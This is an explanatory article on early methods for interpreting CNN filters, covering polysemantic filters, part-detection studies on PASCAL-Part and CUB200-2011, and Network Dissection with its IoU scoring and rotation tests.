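# Decomposing CNN features into filters, parts and concepts: the methods that preceded unsupervised part explainers

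## What is mixed together inside a CNN, and what would it mean to separate it?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a layered program that learns from example images to recognise what a picture shows. It relies mainly on filters, small learned detectors that it applies at every position of a layer's input, and a single layer can hold hundreds of them. Training determines what each filter detects, and researchers who looked inside trained CNNs found that many filters respond to several things with nothing obvious in common. Between about 2013 and 2018, they tried to separate this mixture so that a person could point to one component of a network and say that it stands for a head or a wheel. One result, in 2018, was the unsupervised part explainer, a second network that rewrites the features of a trained CNN (the activation values its layers produce) as object parts without human-labelled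 parts to learn from.

### How a filter works

Suppose a grey image is five pixels wide and five high, with black (0) in its two left columns and white (1) in the other three. A three-by-three filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1 in every row. Starting at the top-left corner of the image, the CNN multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds the nine products. Each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the total is 3. One pixel to the right, the filter covers the values 0, 1, 1 in each row, and the total is again 3. After another pixel, it covers only white, so the −1 and 1 cancel and the total is 0. Moving the filter down doesn't change these totals, because all the rows of the image are the same.

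The nine totals form a grid in which every row is 3, 3, 0. This grid is the filter's feature map for the image, and each number in it is an activation. The activations are high where the image changes from dark to light and zero where it is plain white. Most CNNs then replace negative activations with zero, so an edge from light to dark would produce only zeros in this map.

Filters in later layers work the same way, except that their input is all the feature maps from the layer below, so a filter can combine an edge in one map with a colour in another. If the layer below has 256 filters, a three-by-three filter above it has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights.

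The receptive field of an activation is the region of the image that can influence it. In the first layer of the example, that region is 3 pixels wide. An activation in a second such layer depends on a three-by-three block of first-layer activations, which together cover 5 pixels of the image's width, and a third layer reaches 7. Receptive fields grow faster in real networks because these also pool, keeping only the strongest activation in each two-by-two block, which doubles the spacing between neighbouring activations. With pooling after each layer, the widths become 3, 8 and 18 pixels. For VGG-16, a CNN used throughout these experiments, the same calculation gives 196 pixels at the last convolutional layer, on an image 224 pixels wide.

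That figure is an upper bound. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in their survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, credit Zhou and colleagues with a method for computing the region that actually drives an activation, which is smaller than the theoretical one. The growth of the window with depth still explains where parts get mixed together. A window 3 pixels wide can hold an edge but not a head. Only filters high in the network have windows large enough to contain whole parts, so only those filters can respond to more than one part.

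### One filter, several meanings

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) illustrates the problem with the example of a high-layer filter that responds to both the head and the leg of a cat, so its feature map peaks at both places. The next layer receives the same kind of number from either part, and a person reading a strong activation cannot tell which part caused it.

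The cat is an illustration, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) document a similar real case in *Zoom In*. One filter in InceptionV1, a CNN trained on everyday photographs, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was detecting some subtle likeness between cats and cars, they generated images that excite the filter as strongly as possible. These contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common feature behind them. They call such filters polysemantic. The meanings multiply between layers, so if a filter with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

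A cat's head and a cat's leg appear at different positions in one feature map, so position can help tell them apart. A cat and a car usually appear in different photographs, so position helps little, and telling them apart requires knowing the image's category or which other filters are active. Most part-finding methods from 2017 and 2018 rely heavily on position, so they are better suited to separating parts of one object than to separating objects of different categories.

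Separating a CNN's features is useful even when the network classifies well. Zhang and Zhu describe a CNN that had learned to judge whether a face wears lipstick. Its score hardly changed when people masked the mouth or pasted in another one, because the network was relying on other facial features that tend to accompany lipstick. Good accuracy on test images had not revealed this. Such a shortcut would be much easier to spot if each filter represented one part.

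Visualising what activates a filter does not separate the patterns mixed inside it. In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out that when a filter has several patterns, the usual gradient-based visualisations show either one of them or a jumble. They add that most earlier work had assumed one concept per filter.

### Three ways to respond

A researcher can describe the cat filter without changing it by running the network on images in which people have already marked concepts such as heads, legs and grass, and recording which concept best overlaps the filter's strong responses. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, is the standard example. It gives the filter the name of the highest-scoring concept, or no name at all, but the filter still responds to the same mixture of patterns. Zhang and colleagues object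 that Network Dissection looks only at the highest 0.5 per cent of each filter's activations, so it may miss patterns that excite the filter more weakly.

Another option keeps the trained network and looks for a better way to divide up what its layers compute. The pieces can be weighted combinations of filters, or nodes in a graph. In *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), they are the filters of a second network, the explainer, which learns to translate the features of the trained CNN, the performer. This translation can lose information, so Zhang and colleagues require the explainer to rebuild the performer's later features from its own, and measure how much worse the performer classifies when it runs on the rebuilt features. *DUNE* (2026) avoids this loss by splitting a filter into subunits whose weights add up to the original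 weights, so their summed activation equals the original exactly.

Another option is to train a network in which the mixture never forms. Zhang, Wu and Zhu do this with a filter loss, a penalty during training that pushes each filter to respond to one region of one object category. The filters then need no translation, but the result is a different network from the one somebody wanted explained, and the three expected the constraint to reduce accuracy slightly. The explainer paper gives this conflict between interpretability and accuracy as its reason for leaving the performer unchanged.

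In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped for one of the two more ambitious remedies, either "unfolding" a trained network into pure features or training one without the mixing. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) still calls mixed filters a common issue, and its method splits each one it finds into several filters that each respond to one concept.

Separating what is mixed together inside a CNN requires deciding what counts as one thing. Zhang and colleagues assume that a shape which recurs all over an object is probably texture, while a shape confined to one place is a part. Under this rule, the left and right eyes are two parts because their surroundings differ, though someone labelling photographs might well label both "eye" or both "head". The rule is a design decision, and a method built on it will find parts of that sort whether or not the network's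 own computation is divided the same way.

### Which labels, and used for what?

Several of these methods claim to be unsupervised. How much that means depends on the kind of label they do without.

| Kind of label | What a person supplies | For a photograph of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Image label | One category for the whole image | "Cat" |
| Object box | A rectangle around each object | A box around the whole animal |
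| Part annotation | An outline or a point for each named part | The outline of the head, or a point at its centre |
| Pixel-level concept annotation | The concepts present at each pixel, from a fixed vocabulary | These pixels are "cat", those are "grass" and "green" |

Image labels take the least work to collect, and ordinary classifiers need them anyway. Network Dissection depends on pixel-level concept annotation, which takes the most work. Its vocabulary covers objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours.

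Labels can also be used when the CNN learns its task, when a method learns to explain the CNN, or when researchers test the explanation. Zhang and colleagues train their explainer without image labels, part annotations or texture annotations. But the performers, the CNNs being explained, had learned from image labels, and in the single-category experiments the researchers used object boxes to crop the photographs to the target animals. The interpretable CNNs of 2017 use the same crops, and their filter loss also uses image labels because it depends on whether an image belongs to the category that a filter represents. In these papers, "unsupervised" therefore means without part annotations, even though other labels are used.

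The crops probably matter more than they seem to, because when every bird fills its frame, heads and tails fall in fairly regular places before any method is applied. The comparisons were fair, since the ordinary CNNs got the same crops, but we shouldn't expect part detectors to be as steady on uncropped street scenes.

Part annotations are still used in testing, usually as landmarks, which are the annotated centres of named parts such as the tail. The part a filter represents need not have a name, and the tests measure only whether it keeps a steady position relative to the landmarks.

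### Two datasets with annotated parts

Such tests need images in which someone has marked the parts, and in the years around 2017 two collections supplied most of them.

CUB200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe gathering the pictures from Flickr and paying workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to filter and annotate them. Each image has an object box, 312 yes-or-no attributes (belly colour, for instance) and 15 parts, each marked as a point with a note of whether it is visible. Five workers marked each part, and the dataset uses the median of their clicks as the part's position. The workers disagreed enough about where the parts were that Wah and colleagues used the spread of the clicks as their unit of error.

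The dataset was built for telling species apart, but Zhang and colleagues pool all 200 species into a single category, "bird", and use three landmarks: head, back and tail. That makes the test harder in one respect, since a head detector has to work on pelicans as well as sparrows. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which most CNNs of the period were first trained. The interpretable CNNs started from ImageNet weights, so some of the test images may already have been used to train them. This could inflate their classification accuracy, but it should matter less for comparisons of filters, because the ordinary CNNs were also pretrained on ImageNet.

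*Detect What You Can* (Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2014) introduced PASCAL-Part as part of an effort to detect animals that are curled up, half hidden or very small. Its model relies on single body parts when the animal is contorted or partly covered, and on the whole animal when it is too small for its parts to show. The dataset adds an outline for every body part to the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2010, an object-detection benchmark. The work on CNN filters uses the six animal categories (bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep), which have 107 parts in total, from 13 for birds to 21 for horses. This total counts a cat's left ear and a dog's left ear as separate parts. Zhang and colleagues again use only three parts as landmarks, here the head, neck and torso, because these appear most often in the test images.

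Outlines allow a stricter test than points do. With an outline, one can compare the region a filter responds to with the real part by computing their intersection over union (IoU), the area where they overlap divided by the total area they cover together. CUB200-2011 has only points, so one can use it to check whether a filter's position is steady but not whether the filter covers the part. Both collections, as used here, contain only animals. The researchers chose animals because their parts bend and shift, which makes them hard to locate, but this leaves vehicles, furniture and rooms untested.

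### The field in 2018

Zhang and Zhu's survey appeared in February 2018, three months before the explainer paper. It divided the research into visualising filters, diagnosing the faults of trained CNNs, disentangling the mixture of patterns in each filter, building networks that are explainable from the start, and learning with a person in the loop. They described visualisation as the field's starting point and disentangling as its emerging direction. They found only a few studies that trained networks to have separate features. They presented only two measures of whether a filter is interpretable, and said that finding a promising measure was still a big challenge. For future work, they favoured "middle-to-end" learning, in which people inspect and correct a network's internal patterns so that it needs far fewer annotations.

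The survey is by two researchers who worked on the explanatory graph, the interpretable CNN and the explainer, and every method it describes for disentangling an already trained CNN comes from their group. It also treats the single filter as the unit to disentangle. It barely considers that one concept may be spread over many filters, although other researchers were studying that possibility at the time.

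The main steps, by date:

- **2013–2014:** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, and Zeiler and Fergus, visualise the image patterns behind a CNN's responses.
- **2014:** Simon, Rodner and Denzler use part annotations to pick out a filter for each named part.
- **2015:** Zhou and colleagues find object detectors among the filters of a CNN trained to recognise scenes. Simon and Rodner build part models from activations without part annotations.
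- **2017:** Bau and colleagues publish Network Dissection.
- **August 2017:** Zhang, Cao and colleagues split filters into part patterns with the explanatory graph.
- **October 2017:** Zhang, Wu and Zhu train interpretable CNNs with the filter loss.
- **January 2018:** Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec represents labelled concepts as weighted combinations of filters.
- **May 2018:** Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduce the explainer network. A short version, *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks (extended abstract)* (2019), follows in January 2019.
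- **June 2018:** Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk factor a layer's activations into concepts without labels.
- **March 2020:** Olah and colleagues describe polysemantic filters in InceptionV1.
- **April 2025 and May 2026:** *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* and *DUNE* return to splitting the mixed filters of trained networks.

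## Does a single filter stand for a single part or object?

The belief that a CNN contains ready-made part detectors began with visualizations of its features. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced strong activations back to the input pixels. They kept one activation, set every other activation in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. Pooling discards the positions of the values it keeps, so they recorded those positions during the forward pass and restored them during the reverse pass. The reconstruction shows which structures in the photograph produced the activation.

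They did this for the nine strongest activations of each filter in a random sample. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, and filters in the third to textures such as mesh. In the fourth layer, one filter's reconstructions all showed dog faces and another's showed birds' legs. The fifth layer had filters for whole keyboards and whole dogs. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer filter seemed to have nothing in common until the reconstructions showed that the filter was responding to the grass in the background.

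Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over photographs, and the filter's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the reconstruction. The reconstructions therefore show what caused the activation, but they don't show what the classifier's output depends on. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

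In another experiment, they masked the same part in each of five photographs of dogs facing the camera and compared the resulting changes in a layer's activations across the dogs. In the fifth layer, the inconsistency score was about 0.07 for either eye and 0.08 for the nose, against 0.11 for random patches. The layer therefore responds to eyes and noses fairly consistently, at least in these five dogs. But the score combines all the layer's filters, so it can't show whether one filter detects eyes or fifty do so jointly.

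Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated an image I for a whole category by adjusting its pixels to maximise S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the network's score for the category and the second term keeps the pixel values from becoming extreme. They also computed how strongly each pixel in a given photograph affects the score. Both techniques visualise the output of the last layer, so they are at best indirect evidence about convolutional filters.

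### How many filters does an object need?

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, objected to interpreting a filter from the images that activate it most strongly. If a filter's top ten images all show cats, we still don't know how it responds to other cats. A true cat detector would respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. They called such a filter a grandmother cell, the neuroscientists' name for a conjectured brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

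Precision and recall can test this definition. Precision is the share of a filter's responses that fall on the target part or object, and recall is the share of the targets that the filter finds. A filter that responds to 8 of 10 cats and to 40 other objects has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 17 per cent (8 in 48). Average precision (AP) combines the two over all possible thresholds, and is high only when both are high.

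Agrawal and colleagues computed the AP of each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, on the 20 object categories of PASCAL VOC 2007. They found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few categories, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. They then trained simple classifiers on growing sets of filters, starting with the most useful, to see how many were needed to approach the performance of all 256.

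| Category | Filters for half of full performance | Filters for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Most categories needed around 30 to 40 filters to reach 90 per cent. Different categories relied on largely different filters, though related categories shared more. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the layer represents objects mostly through groups of filters acting together.

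That conclusion is about objects, so it does not rule out filters that each detect one part. A filter that detected wheels perfectly would still have a mediocre AP for "car", because buses also have wheels and some photographs of cars don't show them.

### Asking people what a filter detects

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied scenes because their components are less ambiguous than the parts of an object. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth because they have words for these, but a CNN may recognise faces from quite different pieces. A bedroom, by contrast, consists of a bed, a lamp, walls and so on. The CNN in the study had AlexNet's design and was trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, without object labels.

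"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" asked workers on Mechanical Turk to look at the 60 images that activated each filter most strongly, name their theme in their own words, and mark the images that did not fit it. Each image was cropped to the region responsible for the activation. To find that region, the study covered the image with a small patch at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded where the activation changed. In the last convolutional layer, the region averaged about 72 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical receptive field of 195 pixels.

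For about 60 per cent of the filters in each layer, the theme fitted more than 75 per cent of the images. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 filters detected an object, and many of these detected the same kind of object as other filters. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people at different scales or in different activities, and six each detected a different type of lamp. The number of filters for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54).

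This is much better evidence than a page of pictures, because the workers rated every filter and could reject images. But the test is still lenient, because a filter can pass with 14 of its 60 images off the theme, and the task told the workers to find a theme. All 60 images also come from the top of the filter's activation range, so the objection that Agrawal and colleagues raised applies here too.

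### Turning filters into part detectors

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used the PASCAL-Part dataset to test whether single filters stand for object parts. They converted its part outlines to boxes, merged its finest labels (a car's front-left and back-left wheels both became "wheel") and dropped very small or rare parts, which left 105 parts in 16 object categories. Their main network was an AlexNet further trained to detect objects.

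Every local peak in a filter's feature map, however weak, counts as a detection, with the activation as its score. The peak's receptive field is a poor first guess at the part's location because it is always square and, in the last layer, covers most of the object. Each pairing of a filter with a part therefore has its own trained regressor, a small linear model that predicts the part's box from the peak's position and the activations around it. A detection is correct if the predicted box and an annotated box have an IoU of at least 0.4. In the last layer, the best single filter for each part averaged an AP of 19.0 out of 100 with the regressor and 6.1 without it.

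A single filter may also fail to cover a part whose appearance varies, such as a horse's leg, which can be straight or bent. The researchers searched for the best combination of filters with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. It starts with 200 random sets of filters. In each of 100 generations, it recombines the sets with the highest AP and randomly adds or removes a few filters. The average AP rose to 24.2, with about 19 filters per part. Taking the same number of individually best filters gave 18.8, because these tended to detect the same view of the part and added false detections. Using all 256 filters gave 9.2.

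Whether a single filter is enough varies from part to part. For a person's head, a single filter reached an AP of 58.2, and no combination of filters improved on it. For a cow's head, the best single filter reached 24.6, and it took 34 filters together to reach 41.7. For a horse's ear, even the best combination reached only 6.6.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as emerging in the network if its best combination of filters exceeded an AP of 30. Only 34 of the 105 parts met this threshold. The count rose to 71 when they ignored false detections and required only that a combination find more than half of a part's instances. So for many parts, some filters respond to the part but also to many other things.

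All the test conditions favoured the network, since the researchers cropped each image to the object, tested on the images used in training and supplied the regressor. The regressor may have inflated the scores. With it, the best filter in the first layer, which covers patches only 11 pixels wide, reached an AP of 73.0 for the body of a bottle and 48.7 for a horse's torso. First-layer filters detect edges and colours, and without the regressor they scored zero on large parts such as the horse's torso. When a part fills most of the crop, a regressor can place the box almost regardless of what the filter detects. Some of the 34 parts are this large, so 34 is probably an overestimate.

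The result does not depend much on the choice of network. VGG-16, trained for detection in the same way, averaged 26.1, and an AlexNet trained only on image labels averaged 23.2. The AlexNet trained on scenes reached 18.1, which suggests that CNNs learn parts to the extent that their task requires them.

### Why strong and useful filters mislead

PASCAL-Part has no label for a car's door handle, so a filter that detects door handles would look like a failure. To allow for this, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also had two expert annotators examine each of the last layer's 256 filters on each of the 16 categories. The annotators saw the ten images of the category that activated the filter most, and judged whether the highlighted regions covered the same concept in at least seven. When both judged the same category, they agreed on 79 per cent of the questions.

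To find which filters the network needs, the researchers then set each filter's feature map to zero, one at a time, and measured how far the score for the correct category fell. On average, only about nine filters per category produced a clearly larger drop than the rest. The average score was 69.2 with all filters intact. Setting those nine to zero together lowered it by 48.6 points, while setting the other 247 or so to zero lowered it by 28.8.

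| What the filter responds to, per category | All 256 filters | The roughly nine most discriminative |
|---|---|---|
| A part people can name | 7% | 40% |
| Background, such as grass or road | 3% | 4% |
| Something else consistent, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together | 10% | 30% |
| No consistent concept | 78% | 18% |

(The annotators were unsure about the remainder.)

These figures suggest that earlier work could have overestimated part detectors by looking only at strong activations or by looking at useful filters. The annotators recognised 59 of PASCAL-Part's parts on the ten strongest images per category, whereas 34 emerged when every activation counted. Useful filters are almost six times as likely to match a part as filters in general.

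Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the overlap between useful and part-like filters misled Zeiler and Fergus as well as Simonyan and colleagues. This seems doubtful for Zeiler and Fergus, who displayed a random sample of filters. Their selection of images fits better as an explanation, because they showed only the nine photographs that excited each filter most and left out everything that excited it more weakly.

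The 7 per cent is an average over categories, so it doesn't show how many of the 256 filters match a part in at least one category. A filter that matches nothing on cats may match wheels on cars. Seven per cent of 256 is about 18 filters, and 18 in each of 16 categories makes 288 matches, which could come from the same 18 filters each time or include all 256. This is one reason the figure can't be compared directly with the 60 per cent from Zhou and colleagues, who took each filter's strongest images from the whole collection and accepted any theme, including colours and textures.

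The researchers blacked out one part at a time and found that the parts whose loss hurt recognition most tended to have good detectors (a correlation of 0.65). Large parts generally had better detectors than small ones, but bicycle wheels and human heads had good detectors despite being small.

### Several kinds of image, or several concepts?

One filter in the annotators' study responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues left open whether the filter responds to three separate concepts or to one shared feature that people have no word for.

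In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) had met the same difficulty while trying to improve on visualisations that jumbled together the different patterns a detector responds to. For a detector inside the network, they collected the 1,000 images that activated it most. For an output, which represents a category, they used all of the roughly 1,300 training images in that category. They grouped the images by similarity of their activations and averaged 15 images near the centre of each group. Starting from each average, they generated a separate image that strongly activated the detector or output. For the "grocery store" output, one image showed rows of fruit and another showed a shopfront.

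They called these variants facets. In a version of AlexNet, the first two layers showed no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the type of object. A detector with several facets can still represent a single concept. For example, a pepper detector that responds to both red and green peppers has two facets.

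Detectors in the fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones and combine information from the entire image, were harder to interpret. One responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. It might represent "something underwater" or a true mixture of concepts. Finer grouping might also have separated the animals from the divers. Nguyen and colleagues tried two other visualisation techniques, including Zeiler and Fergus's, but neither resolved the ambiguity. The method Nguyen and colleagues developed can't be used to count concepts either, because the user chooses the number of groups and gets one image for each, however many facets the detector has.

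### Recent tests for mixed filters

Work from 2025 and 2026 treats mixed filters as an established fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, reports that individual detectors often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. Researchers have also replaced visual inspection with explicit tests, but the definition of a mixed filter varies from test to test.

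*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* identifies mixed filters by how their activations arise. It starts with filters that contribute substantially to the scores of at least two categories. For each category, it computes how much every filter in the layer below contributes to the selected filter, then compares the two lists of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their proportions match exactly. A filter counts as mixed if the similarity is below 0.5. In ResNet-50, a deeper CNN from 2015, one filter responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47.

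Unlike the 2016 visualisations, this test can distinguish a shared concept from a mixture, because dogs of two breeds should excite a dog filter through much the same inputs. When the researchers split the mixed filters by category, the new filters' activations on their own categories averaged 114 and 125 per cent of the original, and their responses to the other category were weak and negative. But the clock and cauliflower filter only just meets the threshold, and a cut-off of 0.45 would have classed it as unmixed. And because the test compares categories, it would miss a filter that mixes a cat's head with a cat's leg.

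Other tests compare the images a filter responds to. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) divides a filter's example images into two groups and uses a separate, pretrained model to represent what each group shows. The further apart the groups are in meaning, the more mixed the filter is considered. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) also measures distance in meaning, using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. The paper adjusts its score for chance.

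*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a different kind of test, in which people see nine images that excite a filter most and nine that excite it least. The filter's score is the share of people who then select the correct image. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used human tests of individual filters and found that size alone did not make vision models easier to understand. A filter that responds to two concepts could still do well on such a test if the nine strongest images happened to include both.

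These studies agree that mixed filters exist, but they give no common figure for how many there are. A filter could count as mixed when judged by its inputs but not when judged by the images it responds to, so percentages from different tests would not be comparable. The number of concepts also depends on how finely one divides them. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, describes one detector that responds to doughnuts and carrots and another that responds to aeroplanes and airports. The second could count as responding to two concepts or to just one, aviation.

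## How does Network Dissection match filters to labelled concepts?

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) fixed its list of concepts in advance, which determined how finely concepts were divided. It named each filter after the concept whose outlines in a collection of labelled photographs best matched the areas where the filter responded strongly.

### The labelled images

The photographs come from Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections, including PASCAL-Part. By their count, it covers 1,197 concepts in six categories.

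| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The counts in the table add up to 1,376, perhaps because a word that belongs to two categories counts only once in the total. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program assigned the colour labels. A pixel can have several labels; for example, one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

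Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and ignored positional words such as "left" and "top". Network Dissection therefore can't distinguish a left eye from a right eye, which Zhang and colleagues would count as two parts. It also compares a filter that responds only to cats' legs with every leg in the collection, which lowers the filter's score.

### From activations to a name

Network Dissection runs the CNN on every Broden image. For each filter, it sets a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the filter's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. Because each filter has its own threshold, a filter with generally large activations gains no advantage.

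A feature map is much coarser than the labels, so the method enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between activations with evenly spaced values. For example, if activations of 2 and 6 lie four pixels apart, it inserts 3, 4 and 5 between them. The pixels that reach the threshold form the filter's mask.

The score for filter k and concept c is an IoU over the whole dataset:

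IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the filter's mask on image x, L(x) is the region of x labelled with the concept, and the bars count pixels. The sums leave out images that have no labels of the concept's category. Suppose that three tiny images have part labels and the concept is "head":

| Image | Pixels in the mask | Pixels labelled "head" | Pixels in both | Pixels in either |
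|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 2 | 13 |

The IoU is 2/13, or about 0.15. The second image lowers it because the filter missed a head, and the third because the filter responded to something else.

Network Dissection labels the filter with the concept that has the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues then rate a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one filter matches.

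An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. The invented filter passes it easily, although two thirds of its mask lies off the head. If a mask and a labelled region each cover 13 pixels and share only one, their IoU is 1/25, or 0.04. So a filter can count as a "head detector" when about nine tenths of its strong responses fall elsewhere. This is still far better than chance. In this example, 7.7 per cent of the mask's pixels lie on the concept, while a randomly placed mask would put only about 0.5 per cent of its pixels on a concept that covers 0.5 per cent of the image area.

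The same IoU can also indicate a good match for one concept and a poor match for another. Every mask covers roughly 0.5 per cent of the pixels, so a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent can't reach 0.04 even if the whole mask lies inside it. The eleven colours together cover all the pixels, about 9 per cent each on average, which limits the IoU for an average colour to about 0.055. A filter that scores 0.05 for "brown" may therefore be close to the highest possible score, while one that scores 0.05 for "ear" is probably a poor match.

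Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is more reliable for comparing networks than for judging a single filter. A filter with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an aeroplane filter with an IoU of 0.09 in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. A simple threshold on the filter's strongest activation separated ImageNet images of aeroplanes from those of other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

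### Would people choose the same names?

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers 15 images with a filter's strongest regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of these regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same filters for the 2014 study of scene networks. The workers didn't know which were which. In conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

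The percentages for conv5 cover only the 194 of its 256 filters for which raters had already accepted the human description. This selection favours the human labels and leaves out the filters that are hardest to describe. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, breaks the results down by category. In conv5, raters accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels for part filters, against 88 per cent of the human ones, but there were only 16 such filters. The automatic labels did worst on textures, where raters accepted 39 per cent of them, against 96 per cent of the human ones.

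The method also gave plausible results across networks. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, and most objects and parts appeared in the later ones. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect from input without colour.

### Single filters or random mixtures?

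Network Dissection assumes that a single filter is the right unit to label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already questioned that assumption. It examined directions, which assign a weight to each of a layer's activations. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives one number per image. Using a single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

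Szegedy and colleagues chose the weights at random, found the test images with the highest sums, and compared them with the images that most strongly activated single detectors. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a random set of weights shared features such as a loop at the lower left, and the top images for a single detector shared features in much the same way. AlexNet gave similar results. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that single detectors have no special status.

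Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Rotation replaces the filters with an equal number of mixtures but loses no information, because a later layer can rotate them back. For example, rotating two filters with activations a and b by 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. If the first filter responds to cats and the second to cars, the first mixture responds to both.

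Bau and colleagues applied a random 256-by-256 rotation matrix Q to the output f(x) of conv5's 256 filters, giving r = Qf(x). Reversing the rotation before the rest of the network, g, as g(Qᵀr), gives exactly the same classifications as before. The number of unique detectors in the rotated layer fell by 80 per cent, whereas it should have stayed about the same if random mixtures of filters were as interpretable as the filters themselves. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation.

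Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both. To check whether a network could learn from rotated features without being given the inverse rotation, they retrained the later layers on the original features and on the rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the original features and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones. The rotation therefore made the features harder for people to name but hardly less useful to the network.

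Their examples also suggest that Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference because they looked only at top images. For one rotated direction that matched "head", the top images looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single filter.

The rotation test is good evidence that filters match named concepts more often than random mixtures of filters do. It can't show that single filters are the best choice, because a carefully selected mixture might match a concept better than any single filter. Net2Vec later looked for such mixtures.

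### What the list and the threshold leave out

Broden has no label for some things that a filter might detect, just as PASCAL-Part has none for door handles. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example. A filter for the legs of wooden stools would also score badly, because its responses cover only a small part of the region labelled "chair". A low score can therefore mean that a filter detects a mix of things, something very specific, or something nobody labelled. When the right label is missing, the method may assign a related one. For example, it assigned the label "chequered" to a filter that people described as detecting windows.

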